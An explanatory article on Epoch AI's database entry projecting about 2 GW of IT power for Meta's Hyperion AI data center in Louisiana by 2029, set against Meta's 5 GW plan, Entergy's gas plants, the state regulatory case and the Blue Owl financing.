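# Epoch AI's projection for Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana

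## The Hyperion campus, Epoch AI's database and what a gigawatt counts

Hyperion is an artificial intelligence data center campus that Meta is building on former farmland in Richland Parish, northeast Louisiana. An AI data center houses specialized chips and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running, and the industry usually gives its size in units of electric power. Meta plans to expand Hyperion to 5 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks such projects through satellite images and public filings. Its entry *Meta Hyperion*, last updated in November 2026, projects that the campus will have no working capacity before late 2028 and 2,064 megawatts (MW), about 2 GW, by the end of 2029. How much the two figures disagree depends on what each one counts and the date it applies to.

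### The site in Richland Parish

State officials announced the project on December 4, 2024. According to *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion Artificial Intelligence Optimized Data Center*, a release from the state agency Louisiana Economic Development, Meta would spend $10 billion on a 4-million-square-foot campus. The campus would occupy the 2,250-acre Franklin Farm site between the towns of Rayville and Delhi, about 30 miles east of Monroe. Site work would start that month, and Meta expected construction to continue through 2030. It expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak and at least 500 permanent jobs, in what Meta (2026) describes as a community of 20,000 people.

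The agency gave no figure for the electricity the campus would draw. The 1,500 MW in its release is new renewable generation that Meta would help bring to the grid. *Expanded Meta Data Center Creates More Jobs and Opportunity in Richland Parish* (2026), from Grupo ACS, the parent group of one of the builders, gives a figure of more than 2 GW for the original plan.

Meta's *One Year In* (2025) calls the campus the Richland Parish Data Center and says it will house Hyperion, the company's largest AI training cluster. A training cluster is a set of chips wired together to share the long computation that produces an AI model. Epoch AI uses "Hyperion" for the whole campus and gives its location as Holly Ridge, a small community near the site.

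Turner Construction, DPR Construction and M.A. Mortenson lead the work as general contractors. ENR's *Meta Picks Turner, DPR, Mortenson Team for $10B Louisiana Data Center* named all three at the time of the announcement, and they were still in charge a year later.

The power comes from Entergy Louisiana, a regulated utility with more than 1.1 million customers. In August 2025 the Louisiana Public Service Commission approved Entergy's plan to build three gas-fired plants and several transmission facilities for the project. S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) lists each plant at 754 MW, or 2,262 MW in all. According to Entergy, two of the plants will be in Richland Parish and should start running in late 2028. The third will be at the utility's existing Waterford site in St. Charles Parish, near New Orleans, with a target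 of the end of 2029. Waterford is at the other end of the state, so the plant there can help supply Hyperion only through the shared grid.

Epoch AI traced the outline of the Hyperion campus on satellite images and measured its area at 11 square kilometers (4.2 square miles), more than three times that of New York's Central Park. The same method gave 3.5 square kilometers for Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that serves OpenAI, and 0.39 for Colossus 1, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's xAI. Epoch's area for Hyperion is about a fifth larger than the 2,250 acres announced in 2024. The two figures can differ because Epoch follows the edge of the cleared land and adjoining infrastructure rather than the property line. Land area is a weak guide to computing capacity. At Abilene, the eight buildings planned for computers take up only about a tenth of the site.

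### Epoch AI's database

A campus like Hyperion opens in stages over several years, but the company building it tends to announce a single total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) says this contributes to confusion about what a site can do on a given date, and that the true capacity and progress of these projects had been unclear to the public, policymakers and investors. Epoch launched the Hub, a public database, on November 4, 2025, covering 13 large sites in the United States. It has since renamed the database AI Data Centers and expanded it to 99 sites in several countries. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

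For each site, the core entry in Epoch AI's *Records* gives the location, the owner of the chips, the AI companies that use them, the power and computing capacity, and the capital cost. Epoch tags owners and users as "confident", "likely" or "speculative" because rental deals between AI companies and data center owners are often secret. Hyperion is a simple case because Meta will own the chips and use them itself. A separate table lists the number and type of chips at each date and shows whether a company disclosed them or Epoch estimated them.

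Most of the information about progress is in the timelines. Each timeline is a series of dated rows that briefly describe the construction and give the number of buildings in operation and the power, computing capacity and cost reached by that day. Hyperion's begins on December 20, 2024, with land clearing. Rows for past dates mostly describe what a satellite image showed, while those for future dates are projections that draw on permits, company statements, utilities' schedules and the state of the buildings.

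Epoch includes a planned data center in its database only if construction has started and Epoch's analysis finds "a significant chance of being completed". It also mostly limits entries to sites that open in 2024 or later, adds the largest first, and uses a lower threshold outside the United States. The construction rule is the one that matters for Hyperion, because in practice it limits most of the database's coverage of the future to the next two or three years.

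Past projects give some reason for this caution. Microsoft began a second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, then paused it in January 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* mentions that the developer Crusoe cut its plans for the Goodnight data center in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Permits are among the best evidence of what a company intends, but they go out of date. Where no permit is public and construction has not begun, Epoch has little evidence to use.

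The last row of a timeline is therefore not necessarily the final size of a campus. Hyperion met the admission rule long ago, but its timeline covers nine buildings that are finished or visibly under way, and it stops at the end of 2029. Epoch leaves out of the total anything Meta adds after that, or has announced without yet giving Epoch something to measure, but it isn't predicting that Meta will fail to build it. The timeline doesn't show how big Hyperion will be in 2035, and the 5 GW plan is little help in estimating what Meta could run there in 2029.

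### What a gigawatt counts

A gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, measures the rate at which something uses electricity or a power plant produces it. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW site draws enough power to serve about a million American homes. Gigawatt figures for data centers can be confusing because each data center has several such rates, and companies, utilities and journalists quote all of them.

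The narrowest measure is **IT power**, the most that can be drawn by the computing equipment, which consists of the servers with their AI chips, the network that joins them, and data storage. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, so the site also needs power for cooling, and it loses some power in converting the grid's high voltage to the lower voltage that servers use. **Facility power** is the most that the whole site can draw, including IT power, cooling, conversion losses and lighting.

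The ratio between them is the **peak PUE**, short for power usage effectiveness:

peak PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large fleets of data centers, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for another value. Operators usually publish an ordinary PUE, which compares energy used over a year or some other period. This is lower than the peak PUE because cooling uses less power on most days than on the hottest one. Google's ordinary PUE averaged 1.09 in 2025, well below Epoch's assumed peak of 1.2.

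**Generating capacity** is the most that power plants can produce. A utility that builds plants for a new customer will normally want somewhat more capacity than that customer's peak demand, since plants break down and need maintenance. But the new plants may also add up to less than a campus needs, because a campus on the grid can draw on plants the utility already owned. Entergy's 2,262 MW is generating capacity, so it does not by itself determine how much power Hyperion will draw.

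Take an invented campus with 1,000 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.35, for which the local utility builds plants with a little room to spare:

| Measure | What it counts | Invented campus |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | Servers, network and storage at their peak | 1,000 MW |
| Facility power | The above, plus cooling, power conversion and lighting | 1,350 MW |
| Generating capacity | The most that the new power plants can produce | 1,500 MW |

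A chip supplier could fairly call this a 1 GW campus, a grid planner could call it 1.35 GW, and a reporter at the utility's press conference might write 1.5 GW. None of them would be wrong, although the last figure is 50% higher than the first. Epoch AI's *Data centers* puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, because equipment sits idle or is down for maintenance. For the invented campus, with its 1.35 GW capacity, that is between 810 and 1,080 MW.

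When the Hub launched, Epoch tracked facility power, but it now uses IT power as its main measure. The 99 sites total 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, so an early figure for a site and a recent one can differ by about 30% even if the site hasn't changed.

Hyperion's two headline figures seem to measure the same thing. Epoch's 2,064 MW is IT power. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* and the builder's account both describe the 5 GW as "IT capacity". Meta calls it "compute capacity", which is looser but most naturally means the same.

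Power still leaves open how much computing a site can do, because a newer chip gets more work out of each watt. For that Epoch uses the **H100-equivalent** (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies bought in very large numbers from 2023. One H100e is the peak speed of one H100 on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that Epoch believes most of the largest training runs use. That speed is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so

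H100e = the site's total peak operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Suppose the invented campus installs chips that draw 1,000 watts each and reach 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Each chip also needs power for its share of the server's other parts, the network and storage, which Epoch AI often accounts for by multiplying the chip's own power by 1.74. At 1,740 watts per chip, 1,000 MW supports about 575,000 chips. Each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the campus would have roughly 1.45 million H100e. If the owner waited for a chip twice as fast at the same wattage, the same power supply would support 2.9 million H100e.

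Real sites differ in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic has 1,037 MW of IT power and about 818,000 H100e, while Stargate Abilene has only 824 MW but about 1,019,000 H100e. Amazon installs chips it designed itself, and Abilene uses recent Nvidia chips. The H100e figures are based on peak ratings from data sheets, which no site sustains in daily work, but they allow a comparison between campuses with different hardware bought in different years. A projection in H100e is less certain than one in megawatts because Epoch has to guess which chips Meta will install in a building that opens in 2028 or 2029.

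## Epoch AI's projection of about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2029

Hyperion has no computers in operation yet. Epoch AI's entry of November 27, 2026 keeps the campus at zero until the last day of 2028 and then raises it in two steps:

| Date | IT power | Computing capacity | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 27, 2026 | 0 MW | 0 H100e | $0 |
| December 31, 2028 | 1,117 MW | 2.84 million H100e | $42.3 billion |
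| December 31, 2029 | 2,064 MW | 5.24 million H100e | $78.2 billion |

Epoch treats electricity as the bottleneck. Each step in its projection coincides with the completion of gas-fired power plants that Entergy Louisiana is building. Epoch expects all nine buildings to be operational by the end of 2028, when the first two plants should be running, but the campus to have only 54% of its final IT power at that point. The rest comes a year later with the third plant.

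The wait for power delays the projected start by more than two years. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts work 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power is missing. Two of Hyperion's buildings had finished roofs by April 19, 2026, so under the 150-day assumption they would have started work by mid-September that year.

### From satellite images to megawatts, chips and dollars

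Epoch says it bases its power figures for Hyperion on satellite images, regulatory filings, grid operator data and its own model of cooling equipment. It then estimates computing capacity from those figures by making assumptions about which chips Meta will be able to buy and how efficient they will be.

The satellite images show how far construction has progressed. Epoch AI buys high-resolution images from vendors such as Airbus and uses free, lower-resolution ones from the European satellite Sentinel-2 to follow land clearing and roofing. It has three high-resolution images of Hyperion, the latest from September 19, 2026. No image shows the chips inside a building. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a researcher who had contributed to Epoch's database accepts that limit but argues that images still support broad estimates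 of capacity. The researcher also compared company announcements with images of data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and found enough mismatches to warn against relying on announcements and permits alone.

Filings and grid data cover what is not yet visible from above. An air quality permit, for example, usually gives the number and size of a site's backup generators, and companies often size the generators to power the whole site at peak demand. Grid operators publish the large new loads they expect to connect.

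The cooling model turns an image into megawatts. The equipment that removes the computers' heat indicates how much power they can draw. Epoch fitted the model to the specifications of several hundred cooling products. It estimates the capacity of one unit from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans, and then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

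The overhead is there because the same equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and used its model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. At the standard 3 gallons per minute per cooling ton, and 4,396 watts per ton, that flow equals 211.7 MW of cooling, within 1% of the model's estimate.

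The model can also produce large errors. When Epoch analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Even when the equipment type is right, product specifications suggest the true capacity could be twice or half the estimate, depending on how hard the operator runs the fans. Epoch hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, and they were between 77% and 118% of the reference value where it had some other reference. But Epoch tuned the model on the same reference data, so these results probably overstate its accuracy a little.

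For the number of chips, Epoch divides:

chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The factor, which was 1.74 for the invented campus, is the product of the two overheads. Epoch sets the IT overhead, which covers equipment outside the AI servers, at 1.14. For a data center opening now, Epoch infers the type of chip from what the owner bought in the previous quarter. It can't do this for 2028, so it has to assume a chip type.

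Globaia (2026), a website that maps the sites in Epoch's database, copied the data on September 4. The copy lists 481,021 Nvidia Rubin chips for Hyperion on 1,676 MW of IT power, or about 3,480 watts per chip with all overheads. Each chip counts as 8.84 H100e. Applying the same two ratios to 2,064 MW gives about 592,000 chips and 5.24 million H100e, which is the November figure. The ratios also reproduce the figure for 2028. So Epoch still seems to assume Rubin chips throughout, including in the half of the campus that gets power at the end of 2029. If Meta buys a more efficient chip for that half, the projection in H100e is too low even if the projected power is right.

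Epoch estimates the cost by multiplying IT power by about $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. For 2,064 MW, that gives $78.4 billion. The entry lists $78.2 billion because the exact rate is slightly below $38 billion. Epoch uses the same rate for every chip and year, reasoning that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time.

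Epoch AI's price per gigawatt of IT power is almost the same as when the database launched in 2025. The launch figure of $44 billion looks much higher because it was per gigawatt of server power alone. Dividing it by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

The cost column shows $0 today because Epoch counts the capital a data center has needed only once it is operational, and no building is operating yet. Meta and its lenders have already spent heavily on the site.

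### The three gas plants and the grid connection

The most important filings for Hyperion concern its power supply. Entergy asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, to approve new plants and transmission for "a single customer" in north Louisiana. The commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review* describes Entergy's proposal for three combined-cycle generators totaling 2,262 MW, a new 500-kilovolt transmission line, new substations, and upgrades to an existing substation. A combined-cycle plant gets more electricity from the same fuel by using the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine.

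Before the vote, Entergy reached a settlement with the commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and the Southern Renewable Energy Association, who joined its *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025). The commissioners took up the case in Plaquemine on August 20, 2025 (Louisiana Public Service Commission, 2025), and approved the settlement over the objections of other environmental groups, consumer advocates and industrial groups. According to S&P Global, Entergy chose to build the plants itself because of the need for speed.

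The two plants in Richland Parish have a combined capacity of 1,508 MW, and the one at Waterford adds 754 MW. Epoch calls Waterford "a nearby site", although it is at the other end of the state. The mistake doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it obscures how much the second half of Hyperion's projected power depends on the shared grid.

Epoch gave a separate figure for the grid connection. In the September copy at Globaia, it expected new "power stations" to be in service by December 1, 2026 for a load of 1.8 GW at Holly Ridge. These are presumably substations, since no gas plant is due until two years later. A load is what a customer draws from the grid, so 1.8 GW should cover cooling as well as computers. It would support 1,500 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2, Epoch's usual value for a company like Meta, or 1,333 MW at a peak PUE of 1.35.

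Both are well short of 2,064 MW, which exceeds 1.8 GW even before adding power for cooling. Meta would need a larger grid supply than the one in Epoch's September notes, or another source of power, to meet the November projection. The November entry no longer mentions the 1.8 GW load.

### Where 1,117 and 2,064 megawatts come from

The entry gives the dates of the gas plants next to the power figures but doesn't explain how the dates lead to the figures. The calculations here are a reconstruction from the published numbers, and Epoch may have used a different method.

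The figure for 2028 fits the plants exactly if the peak PUE is 1.35:

1,508 MW ÷ 1.35 = 1,117 MW

So does the figure that Epoch gave in September for the whole first phase:

2,262 MW ÷ 1.35 = 1,676 MW

Two matches to the nearest megawatt are unlikely to be a coincidence. The ratio is higher than Epoch's usual 1.2, but Epoch notes that air cooling tends to need a higher value.

So the published power figure for 2028 probably depends little on the cooling model. Epoch appears to have assumed that the whole campus can draw no more than the new power plants produce, then subtracted the share that goes to cooling and losses. That is a reasonable way to make a first estimate, although generating capacity doesn't determine how much power a campus draws.

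Epoch also seems to have changed its view of what the plants are for. In its September notes, it assumed that the three plants had "a backup role", which would justify using their capacity as a measure of the site's peak. But the commission's ruling calls them baseload generation, which runs most of the time, and Epoch's November entry no longer includes the backup assumption.

The final 2,064 MW does not fit the pattern. At a peak PUE of 1.35, a campus with that much IT power would draw 2,786 MW, over 500 MW more than the three plants can produce. The projection adds 947 MW of IT power during 2029, but the third plant would support only about 559 MW. The plants could cover the whole campus only with a peak PUE of about 1.10, which is close to Google's yearly average but very low for the hottest day of a Louisiana summer.

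The projection more likely comes from the size of the campus itself, which the rating agency S&P gives as 2.064 GW in its rating of Beignet, the company that borrowed the money for the first phase. If Epoch used that number, its total for 2029 is based on the design of the nine buildings, while its total for 2028 is based on the power plants. The entry would then be slightly inconsistent, because Epoch would be assuming that Hyperion can draw several hundred megawatts from the wider grid, beyond what the new plants supply, at the end of 2029 but not a year earlier.

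### How the projection changed

Epoch had an estimate for the site before it created the present database. In its older list of GPU clusters, Epoch AI gave a "Meta Louisiana Datacenter" 2,260 MW and 5.1 million H100e, planned for 2030, and called the computing figure "a very rough estimate". The power was simply the capacity of the three gas plants, with nothing taken off for cooling. The later versions are more careful, and they have moved around a good deal:

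| Epoch's figures as of | Start of operation | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 4, 2025 | January 2028, first phase | Not stated | 5 million H100e when complete, date unclear |
| June 11, 2026 | January 2028 | Not stated | 3.7 million H100e |
| September 4, 2026 | January 2028 | 1,676 MW | 4.25 million H100e |
| November 6, 2026 | 2028 | 1,632 MW | Not stated |
| November 27, 2026 | End of 2028 | 1,117 MW, then 2,064 MW at the end of 2029 | 2.84 million H100e, then 5.24 million |

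The first and last rows both show about 5 million H100e. Epoch's 2025 figure is for the whole campus, whenever it is finished, while the 5.24 million figure is for nine buildings on a stated date.

The 1,632 MW figure comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch's automatic changelog, *AI data centers updates*, lists no revision to Hyperion between October 19 and November 6, so Epoch probably made that small cut earlier in the fall. The large revision came in the three weeks after November 6.

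Epoch moved the start back by a year and raised the final IT power by 23% from the September figure. In September, it projected that Meta would run 1,676 MW throughout 2028 and 2029. It now projects nothing for almost all of 2028 and a third less than the old figure at the end of that year. The new projection exceeds the old one only from the end of 2029.

Epoch delayed its start date to correct its own reading of the schedule, so the delay is not good evidence that construction has slipped. Epoch took its original date of January 2028 from a Meta web page and assumed that all three gas plants would be finished by then. But when the commission approved the plants in August 2025, Entergy's schedule already had the first two starting in late 2028. Epoch's date conflicted with the utility's published plan for more than a year, until the November revision brought them into line.

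As a result, Hyperion no longer looks set to become the world's largest AI data center, even briefly. In September, Epoch AI projected that it would become the largest in January 2028 and be overtaken that March by Amazon's campus in Indiana. If Hyperion instead starts at the end of 2028, it would open smaller than both the Indiana campus (1,925 MW) and Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin (2,263 MW). However, the higher total would move Hyperion from fourth to second in Epoch's early November ranking by planned final size, if the other sites' figures still hold.

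### The margin of error and the 5-gigawatt plan

Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For Hyperion, that gives a range of roughly 1,470 to 2,890 MW at the end of 2029 and about 800 to 1,560 MW at the end of 2028. The increase from 1,676 to 2,064 MW is well within that margin.

The range covers error in Epoch's measurements, so it does not mean that Hyperion has an 80% chance of ending 2029 between the two limits. The factor of 1.4 describes how far off Epoch tends to be when it measures equipment that exists or whose design is settled. Epoch arrived at it while checking its cooling model against sites where it had another source for the capacity. If Entergy finishes the Waterford plant a year late, or Meta leaves a building empty while it waits for a new chip, the campus could fall below 1,470 MW even if Epoch's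 measurements were correct. Epoch publishes no range for that kind of risk, and says only that schedules can speed up or slow down and that sites can shrink or expand.

The range may also be too wide in one respect. If the 2,064 MW figure comes from the campus design rather than from counting fans, the uncertainty about the nine buildings' size is probably smaller than a factor of 1.4, and most of the remaining doubt is about when they will have power.

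Meta's figure of 5 GW is about 2.4 times Epoch's, a gap too large to plausibly come from mismeasuring the nine buildings, so Meta would have to build more to reach 5 GW. In the September copy of its notes, Epoch quoted Meta's claim that the Hyperion cluster would reach 5 GW and added that there was "no concrete evidence for this happening at the Holly Ridge site alone."

That sentence is missing from the November entry, which no longer mentions 5 GW at all. Epoch hasn't replaced it with a more favorable view, and its timeline still ends with the nine buildings. The deletion is weak evidence that Epoch changed its mind, because it rewrote most of its notes on the projected dates in the same revision. Epoch now appears to take no position in the entry on whether Hyperion will reach 5 GW.

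The word "alone" in the September remark allowed for the possibility that Meta would reach its total with buildings elsewhere. Epoch AI generally groups buildings into one data center if they are less than about 10 kilometers apart and share an owner or operator. If Meta built part of the expansion farther away, Epoch might list that part as a separate site, and its Hyperion entry could stay near 2 GW while Meta's own count kept rising.

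## Meta's plan for 5 gigawatts

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, first gave the 5 GW figure in July 2025, when he wrote that Hyperion would be able to scale up to that size over several years. A spokesperson added a target of 2 GW by 2030. On September 29, 2025, Meta's engineers wrote that the cluster would begin to come online in 2028 and could later grow to 5 GW. None of them gave a year for reaching 5 GW.

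Meta still described 5 GW as a possibility when Entergy announced a second power agreement with the company on March 27, 2026. In the announcement, Rachel Peterson, Meta's vice president for data centers, described a site "with the potential to scale up to 5GW" and called Entergy's request for new power plants "one of several factors" that an expansion needed. By July 13, Meta had announced that it would expand the campus to 5 GW and nearly 10 million square feet, at a cost of more than $50 billion. A spokesperson then repeated that the project should reach 2 GW by 2030 but, according to Quartz, had no timeline for the full 5 GW.

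Meta has become firmer about the 5-gigawatt size but has not said when the data center will reach it. Its target for 2030 is almost the same as the 2,064 MW that Epoch projects for the end of 2029. If "by 2030" means by the end of that year, Epoch expects Meta to reach its target sooner than Meta has promised.

### IT power or total draw

The state's release calls the 5 GW "IT capacity", and the regulatory case supports that reading. Paul Arbaje is an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes Entergy's plans before the Louisiana Public Service Commission. In *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks*, Arbaje (2026) writes that Meta wants the site's "peak computing electricity demand", which is roughly what IT power means, to grow to about 5,000 MW.

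One published figure suggests instead that 5 GW is the total for the whole site, cooling included. *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026), from the energy research institute IEEFA, puts the project's expected draw at about four times the peak demand of New Orleans. Arbaje's comparison of the gas plants with the city implies that New Orleans peaks at roughly 1,250 MW, which would put the site's draw at about 5 GW. However, IEEFA may have just assumed that Meta's 5 GW was the total.

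*As Meta data center expands, advocates push harder for transparency* (News From The States, 2026) gives a third figure, 7.5 GW, as the electricity the campus will need to operate. That is the combined generating capacity of all the gas plants, and the campus would probably draw less. The 5 GW is still best read as IT power, which is also the reading that requires more power. At a peak PUE of 1.35, the ratio behind Epoch's 2028 figure, a facility with 5,000 MW of IT power would draw 6,750 MW.

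### Land, floor space and ten gas plants

Meta has quietly bought another 1,400 acres, bringing the site to 3,650 acres, according to *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (Blum, 2026). In its filings, Entergy calls the expansion Project Evest and the original campus Project Laidley. Evest would sit next to the existing campus, according to *Two hearings stand between Meta and its power buildout* (Mckendry, 2026), so Epoch would probably count it as part of Hyperion. The filings also provide some of the evidence for an expansion at Holly Ridge itself that Epoch did not find in September.

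The planned floor area is also consistent with 5 GW. Meta originally planned 4 million square feet, and 2,064 MW over that area is 516 watts per square foot. For the expanded campus, 5,000 MW over 10 million square feet is 500 watts per square foot. Meta could therefore reach 5 GW by adding buildings of roughly the kind it is already building, without using more power per square foot.

The power agreement is the strongest evidence because it commits Meta to pay. It adds seven 754 MW gas plants, or 5,278 MW, to the first three. Four would be built near the data center and three much farther south in Pointe Coupee Parish, beside an existing power station. About 240 miles of new 500-kilovolt line would connect south Louisiana with the north of the state and Arkansas. Entergy also plans to install batteries at three sites and increase the output of its nuclear plants, and Meta would help fund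 up to 2,500 MW of renewable capacity.

With all ten plants running, the gas capacity alone would be enough:

7,540 MW ÷ 1.35 = 5,585 MW of IT power

That leaves 585 MW to spare. Nine of the ten plants can produce 6,786 MW, slightly more than the 6,750 MW the full campus would draw, so one plant could shut for repairs without causing a shortage. The calculation still works at any peak PUE up to about 1.5. The seven plants would also supply the power that the first phase needs beyond what the first three can produce.

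Entergy's spending suggests it expects to build them. T&D World's *Entergy boosts four-year capex plan by $14B* reports that the parent company raised its four-year capital plan from $43 billion to $57 billion after signing the deal. In November, Martucci (2026) reported in *Entergy sees progress on Arkansas data center deal, strong Q3 sales* that the company had signed firm pipeline contracts for enough gas to supply ten new plants in Louisiana.

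Still, ten plants don't guarantee a 5 GW data center. Entergy intends to run them for all its customers and sell power into regional markets, so it could use some of the output if Meta built less. Arbaje also notes that the contract lets Meta reduce its average contracted demand. T&D World says only that the plants will open in the early 2030s. If Meta needs them to go much beyond 2 GW, as Entergy maintains, then 5 GW before 2030 was never realistic, and Meta hasn't claimed it was.

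### The commission's vote on the seven plants

The Louisiana Public Service Commission has not yet approved the seven plants. It plans to vote on December 16, 2026.

According to Entergy Louisiana's *Filing notice*, Entergy applied on March 25, 2026, under the Lightning Initiative, the commission's new fast-track procedure. This was the first project to use it. Arbaje objects that the procedure excuses Entergy from proving that its plan is the cheapest way to meet Meta's needs, proof the commission typically requires before it approves new plants.

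Much of the case has been about how much power Meta needs. Entergy used the demand figure that Meta supplied and tested no alternative. It keeps the expected load factor, the campus's average draw as a share of its peak, confidential. Meta is not a party to the case, so opponents could not question it directly. They obtained a subpoena for evidence on jobs and electricity demand, and on August 4 an administrative law judge refused Meta's request to cancel it. Eight days later the commissioners overruled the judge by three votes to one (McEwen 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*). Regulators in this case will decide whether to build for 5 GW, but that figure is still based only on what Meta has said.

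The commission scheduled a three-day evidentiary hearing to start on October 7, at which the parties could cross-examine each other's witnesses. Landowners have since sued the commission over its fast-track approvals, according to Hawkins (2026), in *Entergy wants their land for Meta's power lines*. They say Entergy is threatening to take land for the power lines. Other groups say the commission adopted the fast track without telling the public. Hawkins (2026), in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*, reported on December 2 that they had asked a judge to stop the December vote.

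### How Meta financed the first phase

Meta no longer owns most of the campus it is building. In October 2025 it formed a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (Miller, 2026), which comes from opponents of the deal, gives the most detailed public account, drawing on a credit report by S&P and reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Blue Owl put in about $3 billion for an 80% stake, which it holds through a company called Beignet Investor LLC. Meta kept 20% in return for the $1.3 billion it had already spent. Beignet then borrowed $27.3 billion, and S&P gave the debt a preliminary rating of A+, which is well within investment grade.

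Meta will rent the data center through a series of four-year leases, and the rent will repay the bonds and provide Blue Owl's return. Meta can leave at the end of any lease, starting in 2033. That date implies that the first lease starts in 2029, which fits Epoch's projection that the campus will open at the very end of 2028.

Leaving could be expensive for Meta. Beignet would sell the campus and pay the bondholders first, then Blue Owl. If the sale didn't raise enough to repay the bondholders and return Blue Owl's investment with a profit, Meta would pay the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beignet owed bondholders $22 billion, Blue Owl was due $4 billion, and the campus sold for $16 billion. The bondholders would take all $16 billion, and Meta would pay the remaining $10 billion. The most likely reason for Meta to leave is weak demand for AI, which would also lower the campus's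 sale price and so increase what Meta owed.

The deal covers the first phase, which is 2.064 GW. It doesn't pay for Entergy's power plants or the expansion, and Meta named no financial partner for the expansion when it announced the 5 GW plan. The deal's price suggests that it also excludes the chips.

### What $27 billion and $50 billion buy

The published prices for Hyperion differ widely but look compatible once the capacity each one covers is taken into account. Epoch's rates for construction alone and for a fully equipped site provide a basis for comparing them.

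| Cost | What it refers to | IT power | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Meta's original announcement, December 2024 | About 2 GW | About $5 billion |
| $27.3 billion | Beignet's debt, October 2025 | 2.064 GW | $13.2 billion |
| More than $50 billion | Meta's expansion plan, July 2026 | 5 GW | More than $10 billion |
| $60 billion | Epoch's rate for construction alone | 5 GW | $12 billion |
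| $78.2 billion | Epoch's full cost for the first phase | 2.064 GW | $38 billion |
| $190 billion | Epoch's full cost rate | 5 GW | $38 billion |

Per gigawatt, Beignet's debt is slightly more than the construction cost Epoch uses and about a third of the full cost, so it almost certainly pays for land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment but not the computers.

Neither Meta nor the state has said whether the $50 billion includes servers, but it is very unlikely to include more than a small share of them. At Epoch's full rate, $50 billion would pay for about 1.3 GW, less than the first phase alone. That total is much closer to the $60 billion that constructing 5 GW without chips would cost at Epoch's rate. Quartz also presents the $50 billion as an increase from the earlier $27 billion, and the two are comparable only if both exclude servers.

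Meta's $50 billion figure looks low even for a construction budget. If the first phase takes $27 billion, $23 billion remains for another 2.9 GW, or about $8 billion per gigawatt. The expansion could be cheaper because it shares roads, water supply and other site work with the first phase. But Meta said "more than" $50 billion, and the total could rise substantially, as the price of the original campus did.

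By Epoch's estimates, filling 5 GW of buildings with computers would cost about $130 billion on top of construction costs. Meta would buy most of the chips in the 2030s and hasn't said that it has committed the money. It can also put up a building years before deciding what to install there, so the $50 billion announcement is better evidence that Meta will construct the buildings than that it will fill them with 5 GW of working computers.

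### Who pays for the plants if Meta leaves

Consumer and environmental groups argue that Entergy's customers are now committed to the project while Meta can still leave. Gas plants last for decades, and Louisiana utilities recover the cost of their plants from their customers. If Meta left early, the remaining customers could end up paying for plants that Entergy had built for Meta, an expense known as a stranded cost.

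The argument started with the first three plants, whose electricity contract runs for 15 years, with up to three five-year extensions, while Entergy spreads their cost over 30 years. Laidley LLC, a company set up for this project, signed the contract. Meta owned Laidley when the commission approved the plants on August 20, 2025, and guaranteed part of what Laidley owed Entergy. Beignet registered in Delaware the same day and later became Laidley's owner. In January 2026, Miller, an Earthjustice lawyer representing the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked the commission to investigate.

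Under the 15-year electricity contract, Laidley owes Entergy minimum payments, and a termination fee if it ends the contract early, whether or not Meta is renting the building. The motion overstates its case by treating the four-year lease as if it had replaced that contract. The better objection concerns who would pay if Laidley could not. Beignet has no assets except the data center, and its bondholders might have a claim ahead of Entergy. Meta's guarantee to Entergy is capped, and Miller doubts that Entergy could enforce it now that Meta is no longer the parent company. Whether a guarantee survives a sale depends on its terms. A witness for the commission's staff had recommended a legal opinion on whether the guarantee bound Meta. Entergy told the commissioners that it had one but, according to the motion, never filed it.

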